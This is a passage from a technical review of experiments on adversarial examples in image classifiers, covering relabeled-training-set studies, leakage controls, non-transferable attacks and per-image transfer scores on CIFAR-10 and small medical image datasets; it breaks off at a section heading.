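Both $r$ and $n$ now predict the training label perfectly, but with opposite signs. A network that relies on $r$ learns that a negative value means +1, so it misclassifies every clean input, where $r = y$. A network that relies on $n$ learns that a positive value means +1, so it classifies every clean input correctly, since $n = 0.1y$ there.

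| Inputs | $r$ | $n$ | If a network relies only on $r$ | If a network relies only on $n$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | $y$ | $0.1y$ | | |
| Random-target set | $y + 0.2t$ | $0.1y + 0.2t$ | Can be right on clean inputs | Right on clean inputs |
| Shifted-target set | $-0.8t$ | $0.1t$ | Wrong on clean inputs | Right on clean inputs |

In the shifted-target set, the attack still adds $0.2t$ to $r$, but the original value of $r$ is $-t$, which is five times larger and has the opposite sign. Leakage therefore cannot produce a right answer. Anything the network learns from robust features lowers its accuracy on clean images, so accuracy well above chance must come from something else.

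In the two-value problem, a linear classifier trained on the shifted-target set by gradient descent from zero weights would put eight times as much weight on $r$ as on $n$, and would get every clean input wrong. The real networks scored 43.7%, so real photographs must contain more than one weak non-robust value. They probably contain many, whose effects add up like the 10,000 faint signals in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues. The comparison also makes the result more informative, because the networks learned brittle patterns even though a visible pattern that predicted the labels perfectly was available.

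The shifted-target result also rules out the possibility, allowed by the definition, that every non-robust feature is the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues reason that the attack would then flip only the useless part, while the useful part would stay tied to the original class and thus to the wrong label. A network trained on the shifted-target set would therefore fail on clean images. Since the networks did not fail, at least some of what the attack changes must itself be predictive.

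### A robust source model as a control

A network might learn something from relabeled images for reasons unrelated to non-robust features, such as the training settings or the presence of small changes of any kind. To control for this, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt both CIFAR-10 sets with a robust network as the source model. At this budget, most attacks fail to make that network predict the target class, so the perturbations should contain few non-robust features of that class.

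The networks trained on these sets did much worse on clean images. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 25.2% with random targets and from 43.7% to 5.8% with shifted targets. So small changes and new labels are not enough by themselves to produce the higher accuracy, which also depends on which network the attack was computed on.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks trained on shifted-target sets using clean images with shifted labels, so "frog" counted as the correct answer for a dog. This score measures how well a network learned to match the visible animals with their wrong labels.

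| Source model for the shifted-target set | Agreement with true labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the source model was robust, the new network mostly learned to label dogs as frogs, as a person would from the same training set. When the source model was standard, the new network gave the true class almost three times as often as the shifted one. Both training sets used the same photographs and labels, and people would have trouble seeing the difference between the two versions of an image.

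The 16.2% is more than noise, though. The network trained with the standard source gave neither the true nor the shifted class on 40.1% of the clean images, an average of 5% for each of the other eight classes. The shifted class got about three times that, so the network probably learned some visible features under the wrong labels. Some of the excess could also come from neighboring classes that look alike, such as deer and dogs. Engstrom and colleagues treat the two columns as a measure of which kind of feature a network relies on more, and by that measure this network relied much more on brittle features, but not exclusively.

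The 25.2% in the random-target control is also well above chance. A robust source model should supply few non-robust features, so the likely explanation is leakage of robust ones. Subtracting 25.2 from 63.3 is not a reliable way to measure the contribution of non-robust features, because the leakage in the standard set could be considerably smaller. A robust network responds mainly to robust features, so an attack on it will change those features more than an attack on a standard network does.

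Accuracy on the robust-source sets also declined as training went on, and Ilyas and colleagues report the final value rather than the peak. They had no principled way to stop earlier. The usual method is to hold back some training images and stop when accuracy on them is highest, but here those images would have the same wrong labels as the rest. The reported 25.2% and 5.8% therefore understate the networks' peak accuracy. The 65.5% agreement with shifted labels is better evidence, because it directly measures what the network had learned instead.

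### A check with new test images

Researchers have used the CIFAR-10 test images for years, and choices that happen to suit those images could inflate a score. Ilyas and colleagues also chose their training settings by a grid search over learning rate, batch size, a drop in the learning rate and random alteration of the training images. The best score from 24 combinations will be slightly too high. This is unlikely to explain a rise from chance to 43.7%, because sampling error on 10,000 test images is only about half a percentage point, but it is easy to check.

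CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected to resemble the original, although its images turned out somewhat different. The network trained on the random-target set scored 55% on it, about eight points lower than on the original test set. The network trained on the shifted-target set scored 44%, almost the same as on the original.

Recht and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is close to a linear function of its accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both networks did better than that line predicts. The comparison is rough, because the line describes ordinary classifiers and has to be extended far below their usual accuracy to reach 44%. But the result rules out the possibility that the networks had simply been tuned to one set of test images. It does not show that the features would remain useful on data that differs more, since the two test sets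 are similar by design.

### The same images with two sets of labels

Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, kept the images fixed and changed only the labels, whereas in the experiments above the choice of source model changed the images. They were studying data poisoning, in which someone alters training images so that a network trained on them will fail. They perturbed CIFAR-10 images toward the class three places after the true one and trained a ResNet-18 on the perturbed images.

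The network classified 78.98% of clean test images correctly when it was trained with the target labels, which look wrong to a person. When it was trained with the original labels, which look correct, its accuracy was only 6.25%, worse than guessing.

The two-value problem shows how training with correct labels could do such harm. An attack toward the other class changes the input to $r = 0.8y$ and $n = -0.1y$. If the label stays $y$, a network that relies on $n$ learns that $n$ and $y$ have opposite signs, so it misclassifies clean inputs, even though $r$ has the same sign as $y$ in both attacked and clean inputs. An accuracy below 10% suggests that the real network relied heavily on the equivalent of $n$.

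Failure with the original labels would not have shown this by itself. The attack might have added an easily learned pattern unrelated to natural classes, and the network might have learned that pattern instead of the visible objects. It would then have failed on clean images, which lack the pattern. But that explanation also predicts failure with the target labels, which the 78.98% contradicts. This figure is not directly comparable with the 43.7% of Ilyas and colleagues because the network and the choice of targets were different.

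Fowl and colleagues then removed all the images of cats from the relabeled training set, and the new network still recognized cats in clean images. Airplane comes three places before cat in CIFAR-10's class order, so with a shift of three, the images labeled "cat" were perturbed airplanes, and the network learned to recognize cats entirely from those small perturbations.

The same network tended to classify clean frogs as trucks, and the shift explains that error as well. The images labeled "frog" would have been perturbed cats, so removing the cats left no training examples with that label. The training set still included many images of frogs, all labeled "truck".

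This demonstration controls less well for leakage than a complete shifted-target set does. In a complete set, thousands of cat pictures are labeled "frog", and they outweigh any faint trace of a cat's visible shape that the attack might add to the airplanes. Without the cat pictures, nothing offsets that trace. In the two-value problem, this corresponds to removing the large term $-t$ from $r$ and leaving the small term $0.2t$. Faint traces of whiskers and ears could therefore have contributed to the network's success with cats, though they are a less likely explanation for the accuracy on the complete set.

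In this example, the information about cats came through the source model. That model had learned from real cats, and its gradients determined every change to the airplanes. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, therefore argued that the relabeling experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors.

### Later repetitions

The CIFAR-10 results held up when the experiment was repeated. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeats both versions and reports an accuracy of 62.0% for the random-target set, almost the same as in 2019, and 33.4% for the shifted-target set, about ten points lower than in 2019.

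Differences in training might explain the gap. Ilyas and colleagues trained on their CIFAR-10 shifted-target set without randomly altering the images, whereas the usual training recipe in the 2026 paper includes random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes. These alterations could disturb faint patterns more than visible shapes, which would lower accuracy most when the patterns and shapes indicate different classes. The attacks may also have differed in strength. Still, 33.4% is far above both the 10% expected from guessing and the near-zero score of a network that learned only the visible shapes.

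Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, applied the random-target version to medical images. They used five datasets of small images from different kinds of scan, including tissue slides and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they trained a WideResNet, a type of convolutional network, attacked only the training images it classified correctly, and trained a second WideResNet on the relabeled results. The attack was 100-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Neither network was pretrained, so neither started with features learned from other data.

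Some classes in these datasets are much larger than others, so Mouton and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over classes. On PathMNIST, the tissue slides, the second network reached 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% for ordinary training. On PneumoniaMNIST, the chest X-rays, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Results on the other three datasets were also well above chance.

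They conclude that the second network must be using only non-robust features. That is too strong for a random-target experiment, because leakage could account for part of the accuracy and the design has no shifted-target set to rule it out. However, some of their other measurements are evidence against leakage as the main explanation. When they blurred, compressed or otherwise corrupted the test images, the accuracy of the networks trained on relabeled images fell to only slightly above chance on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. Networks that had learned visible anatomy should have been more accurate. On PathMNIST, for example, an adversarially trained network kept 45.78% accuracy under the same corruptions, compared with 24.89% for an ordinary one.

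They also attacked the networks trained on relabeled images, and accuracy fell to at most 0.04%. This fits the idea that the networks had learned brittle features, but it adds little evidence, since ordinary training on correctly labeled images gave the same result.

The medical results suggest that the original findings were not due to a peculiarity of photographs of everyday objects, which make up both CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. Tissue slides and X-rays come from quite different instruments, and networks can evidently learn from relabeled versions of them too. However, all of the images were 32 by 32 pixels and all of the networks were convolutional, so the results may not carry over to full-size scans or other architectures.

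### Perturbations that teach more and less

Besides running PGD toward a class, Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset by matching a network's internal activations. They took a training image with its correct label, picked an unrelated image at random, and altered the unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations in the standard network's final internal layer as the first image did. They then gave the altered image the first image's label. The altered image still tended to look like the unrelated image, so its label again seemed wrong to a person.

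A network trained on this set reached 87.68% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 63.3% for the random-target set. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 81.5% for its own version. Matching a whole internal response probably puts more varied features into an image than pushing it toward a class does. However, this procedure had no fixed perturbation budget, so the result is weaker evidence that people cannot perceive what the network learned, even though networks trained on the set were about as fragile as ordinary ones.

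Universal perturbations are single changes that each push many different images toward the same class. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) reports a best clean accuracy of 23.2% after training on images with universal perturbations, compared with 74.5% for ordinary perturbations computed separately for each image. A new network can learn little about the class from a universal perturbation even when the perturbation is an effective attack, so the rate at which an attack fools its source model is a poor guide to how much useful information the perturbed images contain.

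Nakkiran went further and built perturbations designed not to transfer to other networks, and with those the relabeling experiment failed.

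## Does learning fail when the attacks do not transfer?

Targeted transfer and the relabeling results may both come from predictive patterns that networks share. If so, an attack that carries these patterns should fool other networks and produce images that can train a new one, while an attack without them should do neither. Researchers have tested this by comparing architectures, by designing attacks that do not transfer, and by scoring adversarial images one at a time. The most direct evidence comes from Nakkiran, who nearly eliminated transfer and found that networks trained on the relabeled images no longer recognized clean ones.

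### Five architectures

Ilyas and colleagues used a standard ResNet-50 to build a shifted-target set, trained five different architectures on it, and recorded how accurate each was on clean test images. They also measured how often attacks computed on the ResNet-50 fooled networks of the same five architectures trained on correctly labeled images. Attacks transferred more often to the architectures that had scored higher on the clean test images after training on the shifted-target set.

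Ilyas et al. counted any wrong answer as transfer in their main comparison. At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated it with targeted attacks, counting transfer only when the network predicted the class the attacker chose, and found the same pattern. They reason that an architecture that learns well from a ResNet-50's perturbations probably picks up similar non-robust features, which leaves it open to the same attacks.

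Five architectures are a small sample. If the two quantities were unrelated, the architectures would still fall in the same order on both about once in 120 tries. With only five points, a linear correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test. The architectures are also not independent samples, since designers borrow from one another.

A larger worry is that an architecture responding strongly to faint patterns of every kind might both learn more from any relabeled set and be fooled by more attacks, whether or not it resembles a ResNet-50. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) uses a linear approximation of the loss to derive three main influences on transfer: how vulnerable the receiving model is to attacks in general, how complex the source model is, and how well the two models align, which is the only one of the three that concerns shared features.

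The earlier example of two models with one shared direction shows how a model's vulnerability can be mistaken for similarity to another model. In that example, a step of 0.5 along either model's own direction raised the other model's score by 0.18. Suppose model 1 changes its answer after a rise of 0.3 and model 2 after a rise of 0.15. The attack computed on model 1 then fools model 2, but the attack computed on model 2 fails on model 1, even though the overlap between the models is the same in both cases.

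Real networks show this kind of asymmetry. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) measures transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet networks. Attacks on VGG-16, an older convolutional design, transferred readily to Inception-v2, but attacks on Inception-v2 did not transfer very well to VGG. Attacks on the two VGG networks also transferred better than any others, targeted or not, under every attack method tried. Resizing the perturbed images alone lowered transfer significantly. The transfer rate therefore depends on more than how many features two networks have in common.

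The comparison by Ilyas and colleagues used a single source, so it cannot separate the explanations. A fuller experiment could do so by using each of the five architectures as the source in turn, which gives 25 combinations of source and learner. If some architectures are just better learners and easier to fool, their advantage should be about the same whichever source made the images. If shared features matter, particular pairs should do better on both measures than either member's average would predict.

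The trend may also be limited to standard source models. Awad and colleagues trained 36 architectures adversarially and found that attacks computed on these robust networks transfer significantly better than attacks computed on standard ones. Yet new networks learned very little from the relabeled sets that Ilyas and colleagues built with a robust source. These results don't contradict each other, because the set-ups differ and most attacks on the robust source failed at the small budget used for relabeling. But a source model whose attacks transfer well does not necessarily produce relabeled sets that new networks can learn much from.

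*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a possible reason. It compares where pairs of classifiers are sensitive to adversarial changes and finds almost no similarity when either is a standard network. Pairs of robust networks show consistently positive similarity, and attacks transfer better between them, even across architectures. The paper proposes that robustness training itself causes this, because it can push different networks toward the same remaining weak spots.

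### Attacks built not to transfer

Nakkiran kept the architecture fixed and changed the attack. He trained a ResNet-18, $f$, on CIFAR-10 as the source model, and then ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from fresh random starting weights. For an image $x$ with true class $y$ and target $t$, he searched within the budget for a perturbation that lowers

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

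The first term is the ordinary targeted attack on the source model. The second rewards perturbations that leave the other ten networks confident in the correct answer. He then tried the perturbed images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the search.

| Attack | Budget | Reaches the target on the source model | Reaches the target on a new network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | L-infinity, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
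| Nakkiran's | L-infinity, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD | L2, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's | L2, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The attack still succeeded almost as often on the source model, but its targeted transfer rate fell to about the rate expected from ordinary mistakes. A network that misclassifies 5% of clean images would predict a randomly chosen wrong class about 0.6% of the time without any attack.

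Nakkiran next repeated the relabeling experiment with shifted targets. He tested the new networks against both the true and the shifted labels.

| Attack used to build the training set | True labels | Shifted labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, L-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

New networks trained on Nakkiran's attacked images learned to label dogs as "frog", as a person would from the same training set. He concludes that PGD finds features, but that bugs are also abundant and can be found with the right kind of search.

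Nakkiran's ordinary PGD results are also weaker than the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. Their network agreed with the true labels far more often than with the shifted ones. With Nakkiran's L2 attack, the network agreed with the true labels only slightly more often, and with his L-infinity attack, it agreed with the shifted labels much more often. The details of the attack and the training evidently affect how strongly a network relies on the brittle patterns.

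Nakkiran also used an L2 budget of 2.5, five times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, the larger budget changes each value by about 11.5 brightness steps, compared with a little over two for the smaller one. A larger budget makes transfer easier, which probably explains much of the 82.5%, but it also makes it less certain that the change is invisible. The two attacks can still be compared fairly because they had the same budget, but the absolute numbers do not apply to the smaller perturbations of the original experiment.

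### Why ten networks protect an eleventh

It may seem surprising that the attack also fails on a network outside the group of ten. In the example with a shared direction, model $i$ scores the target along $w_i = 0.6u + 0.8v_i$, where $u$ is common to all models and $v_i$ is private to one. Average the directions of ten other models, and the shared part $0.6u$ survives at full strength. The private parts, which are at right angles to one another, mostly cancel, and their average has a length of only about 0.25. Subtracting this average from the source model's direction therefore removes $u$ completely:

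$$w_1 - \bar{w} = 0.8\,v_1 - 0.8\,\bar{v}$$

A step of length 0.4 in this direction raises model 1's score by a little more than 0.3, just enough to change its answer. It does not change a new model's score, because the new model's private direction is at right angles to all the others. The step is slightly less efficient than one of the same length along $w_1$, which would have raised model 1's score by 0.4.

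Nakkiran mentions this kind of subtracting attack in a note. It works well with small budgets, but he preferred the loss above for larger ones because it was easier to optimize. With two classes, the two methods do much the same thing, since moving an image away from the target means moving it toward the true class, but they can differ with ten classes.

### Does the loss add features of the true class?

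The second term of Nakkiran's loss favors perturbed dog images that the ten networks still classify as dogs. A perturbation can satisfy this term by containing no features the networks associate with frogs, or by containing frog features along with stronger dog features. In a shifted-target set, those added dog features would be labeled "frog" and would train the new network to make the wrong association. An accuracy of 2.5% could then mean either that the perturbations carry no features of the target class, or that they carry some but stronger features of the true class outweigh them.

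How far the second term does this should depend on the stage of the attack. Under cross-entropy, the pull on the true class's score is proportional to one minus the probability the network gives that class. While the ten networks give "dog" a probability of 99%, the pull is a hundredth of its maximum, and the term has little effect. If the perturbation lowers that probability to 20%, the pull rises to 80% of its maximum, and the term also pushes down the scores of whichever classes are gaining. Up to this point, the term resists the shift away from "dog". But once the source model confidently classifies the image as "frog", the first term's pull also weakens. PGD rescales every step to a fixed length, so the remaining pull toward "dog" can set the direction of the later steps.

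Random targets offer a way to check. Take the earlier problem with a weak non-robust value $n = 0.1y$, and add a value $v$ that is zero on every natural image and affects only the source model. Suppose the attack adds $0.2t$ to $v$ to fool the source, and adds $0.2y$ to $n$ to reassure the others. The perturbed input then has

$$n = 0.3\,y, \qquad v = 0.2\,t$$

With shifted targets, $y = -t$, so $n = -0.3t$. A network that relies on $n$ learns it backward and misclassifies clean images. With random targets, $n has no correlation with the label, so the reinforced true-class signal neither raises nor lowers accuracy. Any target features that remained in the perturbation could then raise accuracy above chance.

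In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Jennifer Crawford and colleagues ran both versions with Nakkiran's loss on CIFAR-10:

| Training set | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random targets | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Shifted targets | 33.4% | 7.8% |

With random targets, the accuracy was 11.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Overpowering true-class features cannot explain the fall from 62.0%, so the perturbations must have contained very little about the target class that a new network could use. The true-class features may still account for part of Nakkiran's 2.5%, which is well below chance, though the visible dogs labeled "frog" would alone produce a score that low.

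A new network might also have failed because it learned some easy pattern in the perturbations that is unrelated to natural classes and ignored a weaker useful signal. But ordinary PGD perturbations, from which networks did learn, should contain such patterns too if Nakkiran's picture of the gradient is right.

### The reply about the trend line

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that model-specific adversarial examples exist. They had meant to claim only that many adversarial examples exploit useful features, so that fixing the bugs would still leave networks vulnerable. They also took Nakkiran's result as support, because when they added his training set to their plot of the five architectures, the new point fitted "neatly onto the trendline".

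The fit adds little evidence. An attack with almost no transfer and almost no accuracy falls in the bottom left corner of the plot, and many rising lines pass near that corner. The five original points used a budget of 0.5 and counted any wrong answer as transfer, while Nakkiran's published rates are for targeted attacks at other budgets. His accuracy is also near zero, below the 10% expected from guessing, because the visible shapes carry wrong labels, a cause unrelated to transfer.

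Nakkiran's experiment is stronger evidence than the line in the comparison of architectures, where many things differ between one point and the next. He held the architecture, the photographs and the labels fixed and changed only the perturbations. When he removed what the source model shares with other networks, learning failed. Because the architecture stayed the same, this result can't be explained by some architectures being better at everything.

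His method, though, removes everything that the ten networks respond to in common, useful or not. Suppose that networks share both a useful direction and a meaningless one, and that transfer at some budget depends mostly on the meaningless one. The attack would remove both. Transfer would disappear because the meaningless direction was gone, and learning would disappear because the useful one was gone, but the results would look the same as if transfer and learning depended on a single direction. The experiment shows that networks share whatever the new network learns from, but not that a new network can learn from everything they share. An attack that transferred widely between standard networks but taught a new one nothing would show that it cannot.

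### Scoring one image at a time

Nakkiran's attack and PGD are two extremes. Crawford and colleagues wanted to know how many of the examples that ordinary PGD finds are model-specific, which they call "adversarial bugs". For each attacked network they trained four more in the same way from different random seeds, and averaged the four networks' probabilities into a single output, $\tilde{f}$. Their score compares that output before and after the attack:

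$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde{f}(x_{\text{src}}),\, \tilde{f}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}$$

Here $x_{\text{src}}$ is the original image and $x_{\text{adv}}$ the perturbed one. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are by comparing each with their average. The divisor $\rho$ is the typical distance between the outputs for a clean image from the original class and a clean image from the target class. A score of 1 means that the attack changed the ensemble's output for a dog image as much as replacing it with a real frog image typically would. A score near 0 means that the attack barely changed the output.

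Some figures make the scale easier to read. Suppose there are only two classes, and the ensemble gives clean dogs a 1% chance of being frogs and clean frogs a 99% chance. (The scores below take the distance as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the usual convention.)

| Ensemble's probability of "frog" after the attack | Its answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Dog | 0.11 |
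| 40% | Dog | 0.47 |
| 99% | Frog | 1.00 |

The middle row would count as a failed transfer, even though the attack changed the ensemble's output substantially. The score therefore detects partial sharing that a count of final answers misses. An example that scores below 0.10 barely changed the ensemble's output.

Crawford and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with 100-step targeted PGD and an L-infinity budget. The two middle columns give the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10 and below 0.01.

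| Budget | Below 0.10 | Below 0.01 | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 23.1% | 66.5% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

At the smallest budget most successful attacks looked model-specific, and at 8/255 practically none did. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the share below 0.10 fell more gradually, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than manipulating a non-robust feature, and that beyond some budget the attack switches mainly to manipulating features.

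The first conclusion fits the table, but the shares in different rows are not directly comparable because each row describes a different set of images. At 1/255 the attack succeeded on at most a third of the images, so the model-specific examples make up about a fifth of the whole test set. At 3/255 nearly every attack succeeded, so the 39.6% that were model-specific make up more than a third of the test set. As a share of the test set, model-specific examples therefore become more common before they disappear.

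The idea of a switch is less well supported. In the example with a shared direction, the attack always moves along $w_1$, with the same mixture of shared and private parts, yet only the larger step changes model 2's answer. An ensemble of such models would hardly react to the smaller step but might change its answer after the larger one, so its score would rise from near 0 toward 1 even though the makeup of the perturbation stayed the same. Some of the decline down the table could therefore come from the size of the perturbations alone.

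The score also counts any change in the ensemble's output regardless of direction, including a change from dog to cat when the attack was aiming for frog. Waseda and colleagues found that such "different mistakes" are common enough to matter. A perturbation that damaged the dog's features and added none of the frog's could score high. This is consistent with what Crawford and colleagues set out to measure, since removing a useful feature is still a way of manipulating it, but the score is closer to untargeted transfer than to targeted transfer.

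Both kinds of example required larger changes when the attacked network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. At a budget of 8/255, the network kept 61.6% accuracy, and 36.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. That share fell to 3.5% only at a budget of 32/255, which allows changes anybody could see.

### Flips, crops and sharp minima

If the score tracks features of the data, high-scoring and low-scoring examples should differ in ways that don't involve other networks. Crawford and colleagues tested one such difference by randomly altering the images. They had trained their networks with random flips, crops, rotations and color changes, which encourages a network to use features that survive those alterations. An attack that works through such features should still work after the same alterations.

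They made two sets of adversarial test images, one with ordinary PGD and one with Nakkiran's loss, both with random targets and a budget of 16/255. They then altered both sets at random.

| Attack | Target class before the alterations | Target class after | Original class after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 100.0% | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Nakkiran's loss | 98.1% | 3.9% | 85.7% |

Mirroring or cropping the image usually undid the non-transferable attack, even on the network it was built to fool, but barely weakened the ordinary attack. This test doesn't need a second network to classify the images, so it is partly independent evidence that the two kinds of example work differently.

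Nakkiran's result does not settle how these images differ from ordinary PGD images. Ordinary PGD with a budget of 16/255 can push an image far into the target class, while Nakkiran's loss depends on the source model and the other networks at once, and its images may stop just over the boundary. Any disturbance will push such an image back across it, whatever features the image contains. Comparing the two kinds of image at equal confidence on the source model would show how much of the gap comes from distance to the boundary.

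Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual examples. Low-scoring examples sat in narrow pits, where a small step in a random direction raised the loss steeply. Around high-scoring examples, the loss surface curved about as gently as it does around natural images. So they tried sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a network toward weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. SAM reduced the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% at a budget of 1/255, and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. On SVHN, it removed nearly all of these low-scoring attacks.

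The non-robust features stayed as fragile as before. The researchers measured this fragility by looking for the smallest change along the ensemble's gradients that fooled the attacked network.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Average smallest L2 change |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.38 |
| SAM | 0.38 |
| Adversarial | 1.61 |

This is the best evidence in the paper for two separate weaknesses, because SAM reduced one and did not change the other. However, the researchers trained each experiment's ensemble by the same method as the attacked network, so the ensemble used to evaluate the SAM-trained model was also trained with SAM. If SAM makes separately trained networks more alike, the scores would rise for that reason too. The measurement of the smallest change is less exposed to this problem because it depends on whether the attack succeeded against the attacked network, not on the ensemble's response.

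The score also helped explain an older result from Ilyas and colleagues, who had made a "robust" training set by matching activations with a robust network instead of the standard one. Ordinary training on that set gives a network some resistance to attack, but much less than the robust network has. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new network's accuracy under an attack of 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the robust network. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at that budget scored below 0.10, which suggests that non-robust features had come back, rather than that the training set offered no protection against bugs. In a second check, which did not use the score, the researchers made another set of images by matching activations in the newly trained network. These images looked like those made with a standard network, with little visible trace of the labeled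 class.

### Is the measure circular?

Crawford and colleagues assume that an attack has manipulated features of the data if it significantly changes the ensemble's output. Under this assumption, attacks that transfer use data features by definition, so the percentages in their table cannot be evidence that transfer is connected to predictive features.

The failed relabeling experiments and the test with altered images give the assumption outside support. Both compare ordinary PGD with attacks optimized not to transfer, so they check only the two ends of the scale. The more interesting cases are ordinary PGD examples with scores in between, such as 0.05 or 0.3. These weren't optimized to avoid transfer, and a low score might reflect a small perturbation as easily as a missing feature. A direct test would group ordinary PGD examples of one fixed budget by score, make a random-target training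 set from each group, and check whether clean accuracy rises with the score.

The measure could misclassify a useful feature as a bug if only the attacked network learned it. Crawford and colleagues accept that their assumption may fail for architectures and datasets where performance varies a lot between training runs, and they regard bugs and features as the ends of a continuous spectrum. The measure could also misclassify a useless sensitivity as a feature of the data, because the five networks have the same architecture, training images and training procedure, any of which could produce the sensitivity in all of them. For instance, transfer ranged from 5% to 98% in the small networks studied in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, depending on how similarly the networks arranged their features internally.

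*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) gives a reason to take the second error seriously. It compares networks trained on labeled images with networks trained on unlabeled ones, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. What a network learns by one method works well for classifying natural images under another, but adversarial examples transfer poorly between the methods. The paper takes this as evidence that attacks exploit shortcuts specific to a learning method. An ensemble that mixed architectures and learning methods would probably give some of the same perturbations a lower score. The size of the drop would indicate how much of the agreement among identically trained networks comes from their common training.

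## Do the relabeled images teach features of the data or copy the first network?

Networks trained only on relabeled images can recognize clean photographs, but this doesn't show what they learned. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) raised the possibility that the attack leaves faint traces of ordinary robust features in the images, and that the new network learns those. Wallace, in the same debate, argued that the new network recovers the source model's function and could do so without any perturbations. Goh measured the leakage and found it in only one of the two training sets. Wallace's objection is harder to dismiss, and theoretical work since 2024 has partly supported it.

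### Robust traces in the random-target set

To measure leakage, Goh gave a classifier only robust features to learn from. The features were the ten class scores of an adversarially trained linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Each score is a weighted sum of pixel values, $w_i \cdot x$, so a change of L2 length $\epsilon$ can move it by at most $\epsilon\,\|w_i\|$. Goh could therefore prove, without running any attack, that each feature stays useful under every change of length up to 0.25. He also proved that for at least 80% of the test images, no such change alters the adversarially trained classifier's prediction.

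He then trained a new linear classifier to predict the relabeled images' new labels from those ten numbers alone, and tested it on clean images. The right-hand column gives the accuracies that Ilyas and colleagues reported for networks that could use the whole image.

| CIFAR-10 training set | Ten robust features only | Whole image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random-target | 23.5% | 63.3% |
| Shifted-target | 6.81% | 43.7% |

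The 23.5% is well above chance, so the random-target images contain robust traces that a classifier can use. The trace in any one image can be tiny. Suppose pushing an image toward "frog" raises some frog-like robust feature by 5% of its standard deviation, which nobody would see. About 5,000 images are labeled "frog", so the random error in their average is about 1.4% of a standard deviation, small enough for the classifier to learn that the feature goes with the label. On clean photographs the feature differs between classes by its full natural amount, so the classifier only needs to have learned the correct sign of the association.

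Goh reports the 23.5% as "out of 88%", which matches the random-target result for Restricted ImageNet, not CIFAR-10. (A different CIFAR-10 training set, made by matching activations, also led to about 88%.) Goh used CIFAR-10 throughout, so the right comparison is 63.3%. This makes the leakage look larger, since the robust features recover about a quarter of the gain over the 10% expected from guessing, rather than the sixth or so that 88% would suggest.

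Neither fraction measures how much the full network relied on leakage. Goh's classifier had only the robust traces available, while the full network could also use non-robust patterns that match the new labels much more closely, so it may have made little use of the robust traces. But ten weighted sums capture only a small part of a photograph's robust features. Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound on what leaked into the images and expects that features from a robust deep network might raise it.

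On the shifted-target set, a classifier using the same features scored below chance. In these images, the visible dog outweighs any frog-like trace from the attack, so the classifier learned to label dogs "frog". As an illustration, if a classifier gave the shifted class for 39% of clean images and spread its other answers evenly over the remaining nine classes, it would be right about 6.8% of the time.

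This supports Ilyas and colleagues, because if leaked robust features had produced the 43.7% accuracy, a classifier restricted to robust features should also have done better than chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on this set. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept the concern about the random-target set but maintain that the set still shows that networks can learn from data whose labels look meaningless to people.

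The test has a small mismatch because Goh certified his features against changes of length 0.25, while the attack that built the training sets had a budget of 0.5. Some features could be robust at 0.25 and reversible at 0.5, in which case part of the 23.5% would not be leakage of robust features. The below-chance score shows that the attack did not reverse these features enough to matter on the shifted-target set. Goh did not test nonlinear robust features, but the definition limits how much they could leak, since a feature that the attack could turn toward the new label would not be robust at that budget.

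### Learning from mistakes on unaltered images

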